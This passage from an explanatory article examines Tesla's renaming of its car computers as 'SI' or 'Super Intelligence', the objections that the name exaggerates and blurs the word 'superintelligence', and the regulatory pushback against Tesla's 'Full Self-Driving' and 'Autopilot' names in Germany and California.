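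### The objection to the name

Critics objected to the term before the September order. On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* says in its headline that "calling it that doesn’t make it accurate".

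One of the two complaints about the "SI" label is that it exaggerates what the technology can do. For Tesla's hardware, it clearly does if "Super Intelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, and the exaggeration is greatest for the oldest computers, such as "SI Computer 2.0".

The name may mislead few people. A buyer who has never heard of Bostrom may take "super" as vague praise, as in "super-fast". Someone who knows the technical meaning probably also knows that no carmaker sells a superintelligence.

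The other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that the label blurs the meaning of "superintelligence," a word people need when they debate the risks of AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta, for example, warns that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence, by which he means a machine that does not yet exist. Drivers who see "Super Intelligence" in the manual for a car that still needs their supervision may think his warning is exaggerated, or wonder whether it applies to their car. Nobody is known to have measured either effect.

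The news coverage shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of "SI". Giella explains the difference in spelling, but she opens her article by saying that Trump told agencies to use "SI or superintelligence".

The difference in spelling between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" disappears in translation. Mironenko translates Tesla's term into Russian as a single word, "суперинтеллект". Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words. IT之家 translates the "Super Intelligence" in SpaceXSI as "超级智能", which is also the main title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

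Musk makes the confusion worse for Tesla in particular, because he also uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he described superintelligence combined with humanoid robots as the path to a good future. A shareholder who followed the TeslaSI account could easily have thought that Tesla already had superintelligence and only needed the robots.

David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Barack Obama, raises a different objection. In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), he argues that the usual language already emphasizes intelligence too much and "artifice" too little. On this view, Trump removed the more useful half of the old name, "artificial".

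### Who commented, and what the public thought

No AI researcher is known to have commented on Tesla's chip names. The academic whom reporters cited on the federal term, Jean-Pierre Dubé, is a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, and he discussed the government's motives rather than the word's accuracy. According to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, he saw genuine concern in the White House that a backlash against AI and data centres could slow economic growth and "cede technological dominance to China".

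Lawler likewise described the new label as an attempt to improve the technology's image, but he cited a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The YouGov poll is better evidence of public opinion than Trump's own poll, which did not offer the existing name as a choice.

The poll also makes it doubtful that "SI" will help Tesla sell cars. But YouGov asked about the name of a technology, and people may care less about the name of a computer behind the dashboard. They may also come to like a term that was new to many of them in September.

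### Replies to the objection

Tesla has not defended the name, so the replies here come from the White House and others who like the term, or are arguments a defender could reasonably make.

Tesla replaced a vague but defensible term with one that exaggerates more. One reply is that "artificial intelligence" was never exact either, since programmers have used it for chess programs and spam filters, which few people would call intelligent in the everyday sense. That is a fair point about "intelligence", but the new name keeps that word and drops "artificial", which was accurate in the sense of "made by people".

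A better defence is that people do not read product names as technical claims. Tesla calls its fast chargers "Superchargers". For most of the car's history, that word meant a pump that forces air into an engine, but few drivers think Tesla's chargers contain one. If "SI4" becomes as familiar, most owners will treat it as a label with a number. The defence is weaker when a name also describes the product, because customers may then rely on the description, as regulators have told Tesla more than once.

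According to Schwartz, the White House's main argument is that today's capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old name came into use. Guy Zidkia, founder of mylo AI, made a more modest argument, telling Giella that adopting "superintelligence" acknowledged the direction of a technological revolution already under way but did not create one.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for the most capable general models. Even Representative Ted Lieu, who opposes the federal term, would accept the term for a frontier model close to superintelligence. The argument is much weaker for SI4, which Tesla has been putting in cars since 2023. Zidkia defines superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds "across virtually every field". By that definition, the name describes what he expects AI to become rather than the computer a Tesla buyer gets now.

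### Why "Full Self-Driving" had to go in Europe

Tesla gave its driving software a more modest name in Europe while it was adopting a grander one for its hardware. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 9 October that the software was now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" there. Imperatrice's article about the TeslaSI account appeared the same day.

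Germany's transport ministry had explained its objection three days earlier. It called the name "FSD – Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, despite the word "Supervised", because the system does not take over the whole task of driving. Drivers must still watch the road throughout the journey and are responsible for whatever the car does.

TechRadar's headline of 3 November, *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*, is too strong. Tesla itself offered the new name in September, during talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, though it badly wanted Germany's support. The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. The version that Dutch regulators had approved allowed up to 50%, according to Reuters. In return, Bilger said he wanted Tesla drivers to be able to use the system throughout the EU as soon as possible.

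Dutch regulators had made a similar point in April, when they approved a more restrictive version of the system than the American one. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, quotes them as saying "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving".

Lambert calls the renaming mostly "a find-and-replace job". Tesla's new German page was a translation of its American one with the product name swapped, and it still said the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. In the United States, Tesla kept selling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month. By May it had already adopted "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China, which Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026) called "a more truthful name".

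German officials had been objecting to Tesla's names for a decade. In October 2016, the federal motor authority demanded that Tesla stop advertising with "the misleading term Autopilot" (Fortune, 2016). Tesla responded the next month with a survey of 675 German owners and said that 98% of them understood what the system could and could not do (Fortune, 2016). But these owners already had the car and had seen its warnings, so the survey could not show what the name suggested to someone reading an advertisement.

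### Whether "SI Computer" could become a legal problem

California had been stricter than Germany. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The department had accused Tesla of advertising features "tantamount to autonomous driving capability" that its cars did not have. The advertising had also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

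An administrative judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Instead, the department gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot", and Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", which was enough for California but later proved insufficient for Germany.

In both California and Germany, the name suggested something specific about who was driving, which officials could check against the car. A driver who believed it might look away from the road. Tesla also needed a licence from the officials in California and support for EU approval from those in Germany.

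"SI Computer" lacks most of these features. It names a part and does not suggest that the driver can stop paying attention. So far it has appeared in manuals rather than on sales pages, and the Model Y manual uses it in a chapter with "Supervised" in the title. Tesla could also point out that its driving software meets the US government's definition of Super Intelligence.

General consumer law is also unlikely to prohibit the name on its own. American courts usually treat vague boasts as "puffery", praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also allows exaggerated advertising that people are not meant to take literally. "Super" is easier to excuse on these grounds than the "Full" in "Full Self-Driving", because there is no agreed way to measure how "super" a computer is.

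The risk would grow if Tesla linked the name to a specific promise. An advertisement saying that Super Intelligence drives the car so its owner can relax would have the same fault as the old "Autopilot" advertising. The promise would be the main problem, but the name would make it more believable.

The name could also mislead buyers of used cars. If Tesla extends it to HW3 cars, a buyer who sees "SI Computer" on the screen might assume the car has newer hardware than it does. A seller who used the name to suggest that the car would one day drive unsupervised would be making a claim that a court could test.

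The name would probably get the most scrutiny in Europe, because Tesla still needs approval for its software in several countries there. No European authority is known to have objected to "SI Computer". If Tesla uses the name in its German manuals, owners there will have software called "Tesla Assisted Driving" running on a computer called "Super Intelligence".

### The outlets that kept "AI4" and "AI5"

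Most reporters went back to the old chip names soon after the roadmap appeared. Faisal and EconoTimes wrote "AI4" and "AI5" when they covered Musk's remarks of 22 November. The Information used "AI4.5" in its December report on the cancelled car chip, as did 凤凰网 and 刘 when they covered the cancellation for Chinese readers.

Even IT之家, which had predicted the names SI4, SI5 and SI6 on 28 October, used "AI4" and "AI5" in the headline of its 6 December report on the shareholder meeting.

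Musk gave reporters little reason to switch to the SI names, since he was still saying "AI4" himself. Readers also knew the old names and would search for them. In November, 快科技 still explained that SI5 was "also called HW5, AI5".
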